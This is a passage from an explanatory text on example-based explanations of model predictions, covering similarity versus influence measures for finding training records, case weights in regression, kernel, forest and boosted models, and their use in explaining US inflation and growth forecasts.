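$$\cos(g(z),g(z'))=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x')$$

The residual r is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the record's own class. Suppose the two classes are cat and dog, and the model gives the query a 0.9 probability of being a cat. Its residual is (−0.1, 0.1). A training cat with a predicted cat probability of 0.6 has the residual (−0.4, 0.4), which points in the same direction, so cos(r, r′) is 1. A training dog with a predicted cat probability of 0.3 has the residual (0.3, −0.3), so cos(r, r′) is −1. If the cosines between inputs are positive, as they are for pixel brightnesses, every training cat then ranks above every training dog.

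Gradient cosine's score of 0.996 on the identical class test is less impressive than it looks, because gradient cosine uses the label of each training record and raw Euclidean distance doesn't. Even raw Euclidean distance would get a perfect score on that test if the search were limited to records of the predicted class. The subclass score of 0.753 is better evidence, because the residual factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test.

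### Why influence functions score badly

The influence formula is a dot product, which grows with the length of the gradient. If a record's Hessian-adjusted gradient is 100 times as long as the others', the record will outrank a perfectly aligned ordinary record when its cosine with the query exceeds 0.01. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions almost always selected from the few records with extremely long gradients. On CIFAR-10, the same training images came up for many queries, regardless of class. In logistic regression, such records tend to be ones the model fits badly, because the gradient is proportional to the residual.

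With convolutional networks, influence functions scored 0.09 on MNIST and 0.10 on CIFAR-10, about what random picks would achieve with ten classes. Relative influence, which replaces the dot product with a cosine, raised the score on MNIST to 0.82 and on AGNews (with a recurrent network) from 0.24 to 1.00. But it reached only 0.12 on CIFAR-10, which means that long gradients can't fully explain the low scores. A poor approximation of the inverse Hessian might also contribute.

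The score of 0.372 is a good reason not to use influence functions to find similar cases, but none of this shows that they estimate influence badly. In the one-weight model above, an accurate estimate ranks the coldest day first for a warm query, even though citing that day as similar would be absurd.

### What passing the tests does not show

The randomization test detects measures that do not depend on the model, but a measure can depend on the model and still be useless. For example, a program could rank the training records by random numbers generated from the network's weights. The trained and untrained networks would produce unrelated rankings, so this measure would pass the test.

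The pass mark is also generous. Euclidean distance on the last hidden layer passed even though its two rankings had a correlation of 0.62 on the Segment data. Several other measures failed because their correlations exceeded 0.7 on MNIST or Vehicle. Random layers probably still map similar inputs to fairly similar vectors, so a ranking by hidden representations can depend heavily on the raw input. The average correlation for gradient cosine always stayed within 0.07 of zero.

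The two class tests concern plausibility, meaning whether an explanation would convince a user. When a model labels a dog as a cat for a bad reason, the explanation can still be a convincing picture of a cat. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only limited aspects of faithfulness and plausibility. They tested only classifiers, and did not retrain the models without the retrieved records to see whether the predictions changed.

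### Making the neighbours the real computation

Another approach is to predict directly from the neighbours. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a neural network as usual, then replace its final step with a simple model such as k-NN, which predicts from the training records that are nearest in the network's second-to-last layer. Those records are then a faithful explanation, as they were for the k-NN forecast of electricity demand.

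The change had little effect on accuracy in their experiments with three language models. On a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, k-NN matched the original models or improved on them by up to 0.96 percentage points. On a larger dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the difference in accuracy ranged from +0.11 to −0.77 points. With the most accurate of the three models, however, k-NN found fewer of the toxic statements, and recall fell by 5.6 points from 73.9 per cent.

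Su and colleagues state that these explanations are faithful to the wrapper, not to the original network. When the two disagree about a query, the neighbours do not explain the network's answer. Explanations can also become less faithful if the k-NN model uses many neighbours but the user sees only a few.

The paper also searched for a set of training records whose removal would flip each prediction. For k-NN it always found one, with a median size of 211 out of about 6,900 training records on the toxic speech data, so a typical prediction does not depend only on the five neighbours a user sees. A competing method, which used influence functions with logistic regression, found a set that worked for 27 per cent of the queries. On the sentence task it proposed a set for 90 per cent of them, but almost none flipped the prediction, perhaps because it was designed for two classes and this task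 has three.

Even for the wrapper, the neighbours explain the vote but not the network's representation of the records. The removal experiment did not retrain the network, which had been trained on the deleted records. Deleting them before training could have moved every record in the space where k-NN looks for neighbours.

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to images in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet18, a standard network in which they number 20 convolutional layers, and ran k-NN with cosine similarity on the output of each layer in turn. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, k-NN was often more accurate than the network, and middle layers gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, k-NN roughly matched the network when it used layer 16 or 19, but did much worse with layer 15. The choice of layer mattered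 far more than the number of neighbours.

The choice of layer also changes the explanation. For a picture of a blue car on a white background, the first layers returned images with similar colours, and the middle layers returned cars with a similar front. Some of the images from the deepest layers looked quite different but still had wheels. Dong and colleagues infer from the middle-layer images that the shape of the front mattered more to the classification than the colour. This is a plausible guess, but the retrieved cars share many other properties with the query, and the experiment did not vary any of them.

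The forecasts of some other models, like those of k-NN, can be explained exactly in terms of past cases. A random forest's forecast, for example, can be written as a weighted sum of past outcomes.

### Similar texts and influential texts in language models

Large language models have made the difference between similarity and influence matter in practice. A company that wants to know why its model produced a false statement can search the training data for similar texts, which takes little computation, or estimate which texts most influenced the statement, which takes far more. The estimate would be unnecessary if both methods returned the same texts.

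In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared similarity with influence on 100,000 training documents and 100 prompts. They measured similarity with BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight, and influence with an approximate influence function. On OLMo2-1B, a small open model, the two top-100 lists shared 11 per cent of their documents. Unrelated rankings would share about 0.1 per cent, so the overlap is more than chance, but most of the documents differ. For a prompt about opening locked doors, the third most similar document was an irrelevant text about Scrum, which ranked 9,772nd by influence.

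The choice of similarity measure makes a large difference too. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 measures on seven models and five tasks. The measures fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models and shared words. They tested whether the scores from one measure could predict which of two documents another would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only within a family. Across families, it exceeded 65 per cent only between shared words and embeddings. They conclude that measures from different families cannot reliably replace one another.

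Both studies compare rankings with each other. Finding out which texts matter requires removing them and retraining the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* with a small language model of 67 million weights, trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon and used a version of relative influence to select the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then deleted these sentences and retrained the model from the same starting weights.

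Removing the influential training sentences lowered accuracy on test sentences by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores lowered accuracy less. The influential sentences shared few words with the test sentences but often had a similar structure. For example, one test sentence had a long subject about patients and ended with a choice between "themselves" and "itself", and one of the influential training sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

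This is good evidence that the texts with the most similar wording are not always the ones whose removal matters most. But it concerns a general grammatical skill and the removal of thousands of sentences at once, whereas an explanation of a single output usually cites a handful of texts.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by teaching a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from. In one task, the documents taught the model that a made-up function always returns a certain value. BM25 found all the source documents. Similarity between last-layer representations found 10 per cent, and an approximate influence function 59 per cent.

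Yu and colleagues then added decoys, documents phrased like the question but about an irrelevant function. BM25 still found 96 per cent of the sources, because they contained the function's name. Representation similarity found none, and ranked the decoys above the true sources every time. The texts that the model represented as most similar to the question shared its phrasing but had not taught the model the answer.

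The influence function also did badly with the decoys, and its score dropped to 6 per cent. Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the factor 1 − p in the gradient of the usual loss, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next word. When the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes, so the words it learned the fact from hardly count. Removing this factor and averaging only the ten highest-scoring words in each document raised the score to nearly 100 per cent.

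They also ran a removal test on an existing benchmark of real facts. Deleting the documents that the original influence function ranked highest and retraining the model lowered its accuracy by 30 per cent. Deleting the documents that the corrected version ranked highest lowered it by 46 per cent. A poor result for an influence function may therefore be due to how researchers computed it.

Other tests do not settle which kind of measure is better. *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a benchmark with planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Removing the ten top-ranked examples per entity and retraining reduced these errors more when influence-type methods ranked the examples than when simpler baselines did. Yu and colleagues point out that BM25 wins on some benchmarks and loses on others, and that the benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why. Distinctive names help BM25, as they did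 in Yu and colleagues' own experiment.

Shared wording may also become a worse guide as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that as models become more capable, their gradients for texts with the same meaning, such as translations, become more similar. A French document could then affect an English answer without sharing any words with it.

Estimated influence is not a safe substitute for the removal test either. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies found that influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of reweighting or filtering the training data of large language models. The removal test takes a lot of computation, so direct checks tend to be small. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes one that covered four generated texts. Dai and colleagues needed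 270 training runs to validate their method on a model tiny by current standards.

Some developers avoid the problem by claiming only similarity. The models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) come with a search that returns the training texts closest to an output in the model's own representation. The paper describes this as "similarity not causation" and does not claim that the texts influenced the output. The similarity claim holds by construction because the search uses the same representation as the prediction.

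## Forecasts as weighted sums of past outcomes

A k-NN forecast with k = 2 gives the two nearest records a weight of 1/2 each and every other record a weight of 0. Many models that never search for neighbours also produce forecasts of this form. For a query x and N training records with outcomes y₁ to y_N,

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(x)\,y_i$$

where w_i(x) is the case weight of record i. The case weights differ from query to query, but the weighted outcomes always add up to the model's own forecast.

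A straight line is the simplest example. Take three past days with temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees and demands of 30, 40 and 50. The best-fitting line is demand = 20 + temperature, so the forecast for a day at 40 degrees is 60. The usual explanation would cite the slope, but the slope itself comes from the three demands. The line passes through the average temperature x̄ and the average demand ȳ, and its slope is Σ(x_i − x̄)y_i divided by Σ(x_j − x̄)². Collecting everything that multiplies y_i gives

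$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{N}+\frac{(x-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}$$

Here x̄ is 20 and the sum of squares is 200. For the 40-degree day, the case weights are 1/3 − 1 = −2/3, 1/3, and 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The forecast is −20 + 13.3 + 66.7 = 60, as before.

The negative weight means that higher demand on the 10-degree day would have lowered the forecast. If that demand had been 33, the left end of the line would have been higher, the line flatter and the forecast 58. In effect, low demand on cold days counts as evidence of high demand on a hot day. This can make the forecast badly wrong. If people used electric heating and demand on the 10-degree day had been 60, the forecast for the hottest day would have dropped to 40, below any reasonable estimate based on the warm days.

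A case's weight also does not measure how close the case is to the query. For a query at 20 degrees, all three days get a weight of 1/3, although one of them matches the query exactly. For a query at 25 degrees, the 20-degree day gets 1/3 and the 30-degree day gets 7/12, although both are five degrees away.

### Ridge regression and kernels

With more features than records, infinitely many sets of coefficients can fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression picks a single set by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) starts from the fact that this solution can be written in two equivalent forms.

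Let X be the table of feature values, with N rows for the records and P columns for the features, and let y be the column of outcomes. Subtract the average from each column and from y. The coefficients are then

$$\hat\beta=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I_P)^{-1}X^{\top}y=X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+\lambda I_N)^{-1}y$$

To see that the two forms agree, multiply out the brackets in

$$X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+\lambda I_N)=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I_P)X^{\top}$$

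Both sides equal XᵀXXᵀ + λXᵀ. Multiplying from the left by the inverse of (XᵀX + λI_P) and from the right by the inverse of (XXᵀ + λI_N) gives the result. The forecast is the query's row of feature values, x, times the coefficients, so the second form yields the case weights directly:

$$w(x)=xX^{\top}(XX^{\top}+\lambda I_N)^{-1}$$

The first factor, xXᵀ, contains the inner product of the query with each record, which is large when both deviate from the average in the same direction. The second factor adjusts for similarity among the records. Two nearly identical records, for instance, share the weight that one of them would have received alone.

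In the three-day example, the temperatures become −10, 0 and 10 after subtracting the average, and the query becomes 20. Their inner products with the query are −200, 0 and 200. With λ = 200, the formula gives weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on the deviations of demand from its average, which are −10, 0 and 10. The forecast is therefore 40 + 5 + 5 = 50. Without the penalty it would be 60, which is further from the average of 40.

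The inner product differs from the distances used to find nearest neighbours. With a single training record x₁, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\langle x,x_1\rangle}{\langle x_1,x_1\rangle+\lambda}$$

Without a penalty, this value is 1 if the query equals the record, −1 if it is the exact opposite, and 2 if it lies twice as far from the average in the same direction. So a record can get more weight for a query that differs from it than for one that matches it exactly. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call the weights proximity scores, but they combine similarity with extrapolation.

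With many features, ordinary least squares takes the inner product after rotating and rescaling the features as Mahalanobis distance does. This step does not use the outcomes, y, and neither does the ridge formula for case weights. So if a ridge model that forecasts inflation and one that forecasts unemployment use the same features and the same λ, each past quarter has the same case weight in both models. Their forecasts differ only because the weights multiply different outcomes.

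Kernel ridge regression replaces the inner product with another function of two inputs, called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula for the case weights keeps its form, with kernel values in place of xXᵀ and XXᵀ. The number σ sets how quickly similarity fades, and so how many records share the weight. With σ = 10 degrees and λ = 1, the forecast for the 40-degree day is about 43. Most of the weight goes to the 30-degree day, but the query is too far from all three days to move the forecast much above the average.

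### Shared leaves in a random forest

A regression tree sorts records into groups called leaves by asking questions such as whether the temperature is above 25 degrees. Its forecast is the average outcome of the training records in the query's leaf. A random forest averages the forecasts of many such trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. With B trees, and n_b(x) training records in the query's leaf of tree b, the case weight is

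$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1[\,i\text{ shares the query's leaf in tree }b\,]}{n_b(x)}$$

Suppose a forest has two trees, both grown on all three days. One tree puts the 10- and 20-degree days in one leaf and the 30-degree day in another. The other tree separates the 10-degree day from the two warmer ones. For the 40-degree query, the trees forecast 50 and 45, and the forest forecasts their average, 47.5. The case weights are 0, 1/4 and 3/4 for the 10-, 20- and 30-degree days.

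An older measure, also called forest proximity, is the share of trees in which two records land in the same leaf. For the same query, its values are 0, 1/2 and 1. Using these values as weights, rescaled to add up to one, gives a forecast of 46.7, which is not what the forest predicts. This measure ignores leaf size, although a record alone in its leaf affects the forecast more than one that shares a leaf with a hundred others.

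Random sampling adds another complication, because a tree's sample usually repeats some records and omits others. *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (Li, Sarmah and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original measure treats both kinds of record alike and may overstate similarity. A later version uses only the records omitted from a tree's sample, but those records did not contribute to that tree's forecast.

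Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, solved the problem by counting each record as many times as it appears in the sample. When the query is itself a training record, they average only over trees grown without it. They proved that the resulting weights exactly reproduce the forest's forecasts for these left-out records. The same construction works for a new query, which no tree has seen. In classification, the weights reproduce the predicted class.

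A forest's case weights are never negative and add up to one, so its forecast can't fall outside the range of past outcomes. For example, no forest trained on the three days could predict demand above 50.

### Boosted trees

Boosting also combines trees, but grows them one after another. The forecast starts at the average outcome, each new tree is fitted to the errors that remain, and the model adds a fraction η of that tree's output. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, showed how to trace the forecast back to the original outcomes when the model minimises squared error. If row i of the matrix K_t contains the case weights for training record i after t trees, and W_t is the matrix that averages values within the leaves of tree t, then

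$$K_t=K_{t-1}+\eta\,W_t\,(I-K_{t-1})$$

The term I − K_{t−1} expresses the remaining errors as weighted sums of outcomes. The new tree averages these errors within its leaves, so its predictions are also weighted sums of outcomes. A similar calculation gives the weights for a new query.

The two trees from the forest show how negative weights arise. With η = 1, the first tree predicts 35 for the 10- and 20-degree days and 50 for the 30-degree day. The errors are −5, 5 and 0. The second tree groups the 20- and 30-degree days, whose average error is 2.5, so the forecast for the 40-degree query becomes 50 + 2.5 = 52.5. Higher demand on the 10-degree day would have raised the first tree's prediction for the 20-degree day, leaving a smaller error for the second tree to correct. This would have lowered the forecast for the query, so the 10-degree day has a negative case weight, −1/4.

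| Model | 10-degree day | 20-degree day | 30-degree day | Forecast | Exact, given fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 60 | features |
| Ridge, λ = 200 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 50 | features and λ |
| Gaussian kernel ridge | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 43.2 | features, λ and kernel |
| Forest of two trees | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 47.5 | splits |
| Boosting, same two trees | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 52.5 | splits and η |

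Computing all the case weights of a large boosted model is impractical because a million training records would need an 8-terabyte matrix. Geertsema and Lu therefore work backwards through the trees and compute only the weights for the forecast being explained. With 10 million records and 100 trees, explaining ten forecasts took about two minutes.

The condition in the table's last column matters when someone asks what the forecast would have been if a past outcome had been different. Suppose the three demands were 30, 48 and 50. A tree with a single split separates the 10-degree day from the other two and forecasts 49 for the 40-degree day, with weights of 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If demand on the 20-degree day had been 32 instead, the same weights would give a forecast of 41. But a tree trained on demands of 30, 32 and 50 would split between 20 and 30 degrees and forecast 50. The two forecasts differ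 because the outcomes also determine where the tree splits, and the weights describe only how it averages.

Geertsema and Lu tested their case weights by removing the records with the largest weights (up to 2 per cent of the data), retraining the model and measuring how far the forecast moved. They compared the weights with three other ways of ranking the records. Removal by case weight moved the forecasts most on 14 of 20 datasets and was not significantly worse than the best method on 18. On data about Titanic passengers, the average change was 14.0, against 9.8 for the next-best method and 1.3 for random removal. So the weights are a good guide to which records matter for a boosted model, but they do not give the size of the effect.

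### Where the identity is approximate or fails

The last layer of a neural network that forecasts a number is usually linear, so fitting it with the earlier layers held fixed is a regression on the hidden representations. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore run a ridge regression on those representations to obtain case weights. They choose the penalty λ so that the ridge forecasts match the network's as closely as possible. The match is approximate because training normally stops before the last layer reaches its optimum, but they report a replication accuracy above 99 per cent.

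Geertsema and Lu, however, prove that ordinary neural networks have no fixed case weights. The two results are compatible because, in the proof, the hidden layers can change with the outcomes. In a two-layer network, the first training step makes the coefficients of both layers depend on a given outcome. The forecast multiplies the two layers, so it contains the square of that outcome, which no sum with fixed weights can reproduce. The ridge method's weights describe the last step of a computation whose earlier steps used the outcomes.

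In classification, a forest's predicted probability is still an exact weighted sum of the outcomes, coded as 0 and 1. But a boosted classifier normally starts from the logarithm of the odds, log(ȳ/(1 − ȳ)), which is not a weighted sum of the outcomes. Boosted predictions also stop being weighted sums under some other measures of error. If a model minimises absolute errors, for instance, each tree is fitted only to the signs of the errors.

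Tabular foundation models, a recent alternative, read a whole table of training records together with the query and predict without further training. Some theories describe this process as a weighted sum with weights that depend only on the features. Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested five public models and found that none works this way, because changing one past outcome altered the influence of the others. In their example, a model might discount an unusually high house price if it stands alone but give it more weight if nearby houses were expensive too.

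The software rescales the outcomes to a fixed mean and spread before they reach the network. A network may contain terms that are zero for all properly rescaled outcomes and so never affect a forecast. These terms still appear in the derivatives, which can make fixed weights look as if they change. So Nguyen and colleagues built a test that depends only on forecasts for properly rescaled outcomes. Untrained copies of the models showed far less interaction between outcomes, so most of the interaction seems to come from training.

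A foundation model can also be designed to predict with a weighted sum. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last stage of such a model with a kernel, so that each prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes. The resulting model performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Nguyen and colleagues object that the kernel compares representations the model has already computed from features and outcomes together. Changing one past outcome could therefore change all the weights, even though each prediction is exactly a weighted average.

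### Case weights as a portfolio

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues apply case weights to economic forecasting, where datasets cover few time periods but many variables. The work they presented at the European Central Bank in March 2026 used 252 quarters of US data, from 1961 to early 2024. They expanded 245 economic and financial series into 1,732 regressors by adding past values and moving averages. For their forecasts of recent years, they trained the models on the 235 quarters up to the end of 2019. Explaining each forecast by features would mean dividing it among 1,732 correlated regressors, whereas explaining it by cases means dividing it among 235 quarters, many of which economists know well.

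They treat the case weights as a portfolio of past quarters and describe it with four measures from finance. The last column of the table below shows them applied to the straight-line forecast for the 40-degree day.

| Measure | Formula | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | $\sum_{i\in\text{top }5\%}\lvert w_i\rvert\,/\,\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | 0.57 (largest weight only) |
| Leverage | $\sum_i w_i$ | 1 |
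| Short position | $\sum_{w_i<0} w_i$ | −0.67 |
| Turnover | $\sum_j\sum_i\lvert w_{j,i}-w_{j-1,i}\rvert$ | 1 (if the previous query was 30 degrees) |

Concentration is the share of the total absolute weight held by the 5 per cent of quarters with the largest weights. If all quarters had equal weight, it would be about 0.05. A high value means the forecast depends on a few episodes, which an analyst can examine one by one. For example, boosted trees had a concentration of 0.63 when forecasting the change in unemployment for early 2009, and relied mainly on the first quarter of 1975.

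The model amplifies past outcomes when leverage is above 1 and dampens them when it is below 1. The short position is the sum of the negative weights, so it shows how far the forecast relies on the opposite of what happened in past quarters. Turnover is the sum of the changes in the weights from each forecast to the next. High turnover may be reasonable in a crisis, but it would be odd if the present were rated most similar to the late 1970s in one quarter and to 1997 in the next.

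The values for the inflation forecasts differ widely between models. The factor model in the table is a regression on past inflation and a few summaries of all the series. The structured network has separate parts for inflation expectations, economic slack and commodity prices.

| Model | Concentration, 2021 Q1 | Concentration, 2022 Q2 | Leverage, 2022 Q2 | Short position, 2022 Q2 | Turnover, 2020–24 |
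|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 0.15 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Neural network | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 15.7 |
| Structured network | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.85 | −0.50 | 27.0 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.00 | −1.97 | 89.6 |
| Ridge | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −1.68 | 97.8 |
| Factor model | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.00 | −1.14 | 264.9 |

The factor model's weights add up to 1, but they changed by a total of about 16 from one quarter to the next, so its forecasts would be hard to present as stable comparisons with particular episodes. The tree-based models' forecasts are much easier to interpret as such comparisons.

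### Inflation in 2021–22 and growth in 2025

In early 2021 economists disagreed about whether rising inflation would last. First-quarter inflation turned out to be 4 per cent. The forest, the plain neural network and the factor model weighted the whole period fairly evenly and forecast roughly the long-run average of 3.6 per cent. Ridge regression gave more weight to the 2010s and forecast close to 2 per cent.

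Two models gave weight to outcomes from the 1970s. The structured network gave its largest weight to the second quarter of 1979, at the start of the second oil crisis, but also gave considerable weight to recent years of low inflation. Kernel ridge gave weight to both inflation surges of the 1970s, and its inflation forecast was too high. One quarter later, the structured network also gave weight to both surges and correctly forecast inflation of about 5 per cent.

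By the peak in the second quarter of 2022, nearly all the models gave high weight to the 1970s, though to slightly different quarters. The boosted trees and the plain network put their largest weights on the third quarter of 1973 and the fourth quarter of 1978, when the two oil crises were beginning. Kernel ridge put its largest weights on quarters nearly two years later, in 1975 and 1980. Ridge regression did not treat the period as similar to the 1970s and missed most of the surge.

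Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that by mid-2021 these weights would have given an analyst quantitative support for expecting high inflation to return, but this holds only if the analyst trusted the structured network. The plain network matched the same quarter to 2009, 2015 and other periods of falling inflation, and its forecast was 7.5 percentage points too low. The weights explain why the two models disagreed, but in mid-2021 they could not have shown which was right. An analyst could still have rejected the plain network's matches because inflation was already rising.

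Finding the right decade early also did not make the models much more accurate overall. From 2021 to early 2024, the structured network's typical error was 10 per cent smaller than that of a simple model based on the previous four quarters of inflation, and kernel ridge's was 3 per cent smaller. All the models had done badly in the third quarter of 2020, just after the first pandemic shock.

The models also disagreed about economic growth in the first quarter of 2025, which they forecast using data up to early 2024. The neural network and the forest predicted a mild contraction. In their policy brief, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trace the network's forecast to the financial crisis of 2008, the recession of the early 1990s and the recession of the early 1980s, when the central bank had also raised interest rates quickly to fight inflation. Ridge regression gave low weights to all periods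 and forecast roughly average growth.

The pessimistic forecasts were open to doubt. In 2022 the network and the forest had predicted a contraction in early 2023, based on the financial crisis and earlier periods of rising interest rates, but the contraction did not happen. A past episode can resemble the present on every measure the model uses and still have a different outcome.

A quarter with a large weight may also contribute little to the forecast, because its contribution is the weight times the outcome. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues plot contributions relative to a forecast that weights all quarters equally. For the recovery in late 2009, several models gave high weights to earlier recoveries, but growth in those quarters had been close to average, so the forecasts stayed near the average.

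A forest's contributions are especially easy to read for recessions, because the outcome is 1 for a month in recession and 0 for any other month. The predicted probability is therefore the total weight on recession months. The forest's probability of a recession in May 2025 was about 70 per cent, so about 70 per cent of its weight fell on past recessions. Potjagailo (2026) points out in *Discussion of "Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts"* that such weights show which episodes matter but not why.

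### Bond prices and the errors of the neighbours

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues concede that reading individual weights is of little use in large datasets with no time order, because there are too many cases and no familiar episodes. A study at the investment company BlackRock used case weights on such data and found the neighbours' errors more useful than the neighbours themselves.

Many corporate bonds trade less than once a day, so their current price is uncertain. In *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest to predict the difference between the price of the next trade and the previous day's closing price. The forest used 18 features, including a rough initial estimate from recent trades and quotes, and reduced the typical error of that estimate by about 9 per cent.

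They then used Rhodes, Cutler and Moon's formula to compute the case weights for 50 new trades. On average, the 500 most heavily weighted of the 7,500 training trades were enough to reproduce the forest's forecast closely. That is far too many for anyone to read, and a trader who saw only the top three would see a small part of the calculation.

The weights are more useful for judging how far to trust a forecast. Rosaler and colleagues take the forest's error on each training trade and average these errors using the case weights for the new trade:

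$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,\lvert y_i-\hat y_i\rvert$$

A high score means the model did badly on the past trades that count most in its current forecast. The forest's errors on new trades rose steadily with the score. One poor forecast had a score of 36.67, about twice the average training error of 18.27, while a forecast close to the actual price had a score of 7.23. Since the score does not use the new trade's price, a trader can compute it before deciding whether to rely on the forecast.

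The same approach worked when the forest only had to predict whether the price would rise or fall. In one wrong prediction, two training trades dominated the vote because the new trade lay between them in a part of the data with few others. The weighted share of trades in the predicted direction was 0.62, compared with 0.98 in a correct prediction to which many trades contributed.

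## How the explanation depends on the training sample

All the methods described so far explain a forecast with records from the training sample, so a different sample can give a different explanation. A search can return only records in that sample. The sample also affects the model and often the similarity measure, so retraining on other records can change both the forecast and the order of the neighbours.

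The electricity example shows what happens when only the training records change. If the 29-degree day, with its demand of 49, is deleted, the 31-degree day is still 1.4 away from the query (30, 70), but the days at 28 and 32 degrees now tie for second place at 2.8. A k-NN model with k = 2 forecasts 49.5 if the software picks the cooler day and 51.5 if it picks the warmer one. Deleting the 31-degree day as well leaves the days at 28 and 32 degrees as the neighbours. The forecast is then 50, the same as the original, but the explanation has no day in common with the original one.

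A neural network's forecast could change only if the forecaster retrained it without the two days.

Deleting a record that no explanation would cite can also change which cases are nearest. The 10-degree day is never a neighbour of (30, 70) with k = 2, but without it the standard deviation of temperature falls from 7.7 to 4.2 degrees. Each degree then counts for nearly twice as much under standardised Euclidean distance. If the data also contained air pressure, and its spread stayed the same, this could change which days are nearest.

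Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, define a set of training records as strongly influencing an explanation if training without it changes the explanation substantially, on average over the randomness in training. They apply this general definition to counterfactuals. When the explanation is a list of similar cases, every record on the list has some influence in this sense, because deleting it from the training data also takes it off the list. A more useful test is whether the case that replaces it supports a different forecast.

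### Sparse coverage

A search for the nearest record always finds one, however far away it is. For a day with T = 40 and H = 80, the nearest records are the days at 32 and 31 degrees, which are 11.3 and 12.7 away, and the k-NN forecast is 51.5. Demand in these invented data is always the average of temperature and humidity, so the right forecast would be 60 if the pattern continued. The explanation that the two most similar past days had demands of 52 and 51 would be true, but it would read just like the one for (30, 70), even though the nearest day is eight times as far away.

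More data would help, but slowly if there are many features. Suppose N records are spread evenly over a region with m features. The expected number of records within a distance r of the query is proportional to N rᵐ, because volume grows with the m-th power of the radius. The nearest record is typically at the distance where this number reaches about 1, so

$$r_{\text{nearest}}\propto N^{-1/m}$$

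Halving the typical distance takes 2ᵐ times as many records. With 2 features that means four times as many, but with 10 features it means 1,024 times as many. A utility with 1,000 days of data would need about a million days, or 2,800 years. (This is a separate problem from the concentration of distances, which concerns how much nearer the nearest record is than the others.)

Real data are often easier to cover because their features vary together. The six days in the example all lie on a straight line, so doubling the number of records along that line would be enough to halve the distance. Coverage is rarely even, though. Most records describe ordinary conditions, but people are more likely to want an explanation for a heatwave forecast.

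### The inflation forecast for the third quarter of 2020

The economic forecasts discussed above include a case with no close precedent in the training data. To forecast US inflation for the third quarter of 2020, the models used data from the second quarter, when the pandemic had shut down much of the economy. They were trained on data from 1961 to 2019, which included no such shutdown. Inflation was 4.5 per cent. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that every model's forecast was too low, with some as low as −5 per cent.

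The case weights show that the models' forecasts relied far too much on the financial crisis, particularly the fourth quarter of 2008, when oil prices had also fallen sharply. The comparison had some basis, since both episodes combined a stock market crash with a steep drop in economic activity. But inflation did not fall in 2020 as it had in the financial crisis.

| Model | Concentration | Leverage | Short position |
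|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 3.18 | −0.13 |
| Structured network | 0.18 | 0.43 | −2.41 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.22 | 0.99 | −2.42 |
| Ridge | 0.16 | 1.00 | −5.27 |
| Factor model | 0.16 | 1.00 | −18.78 |

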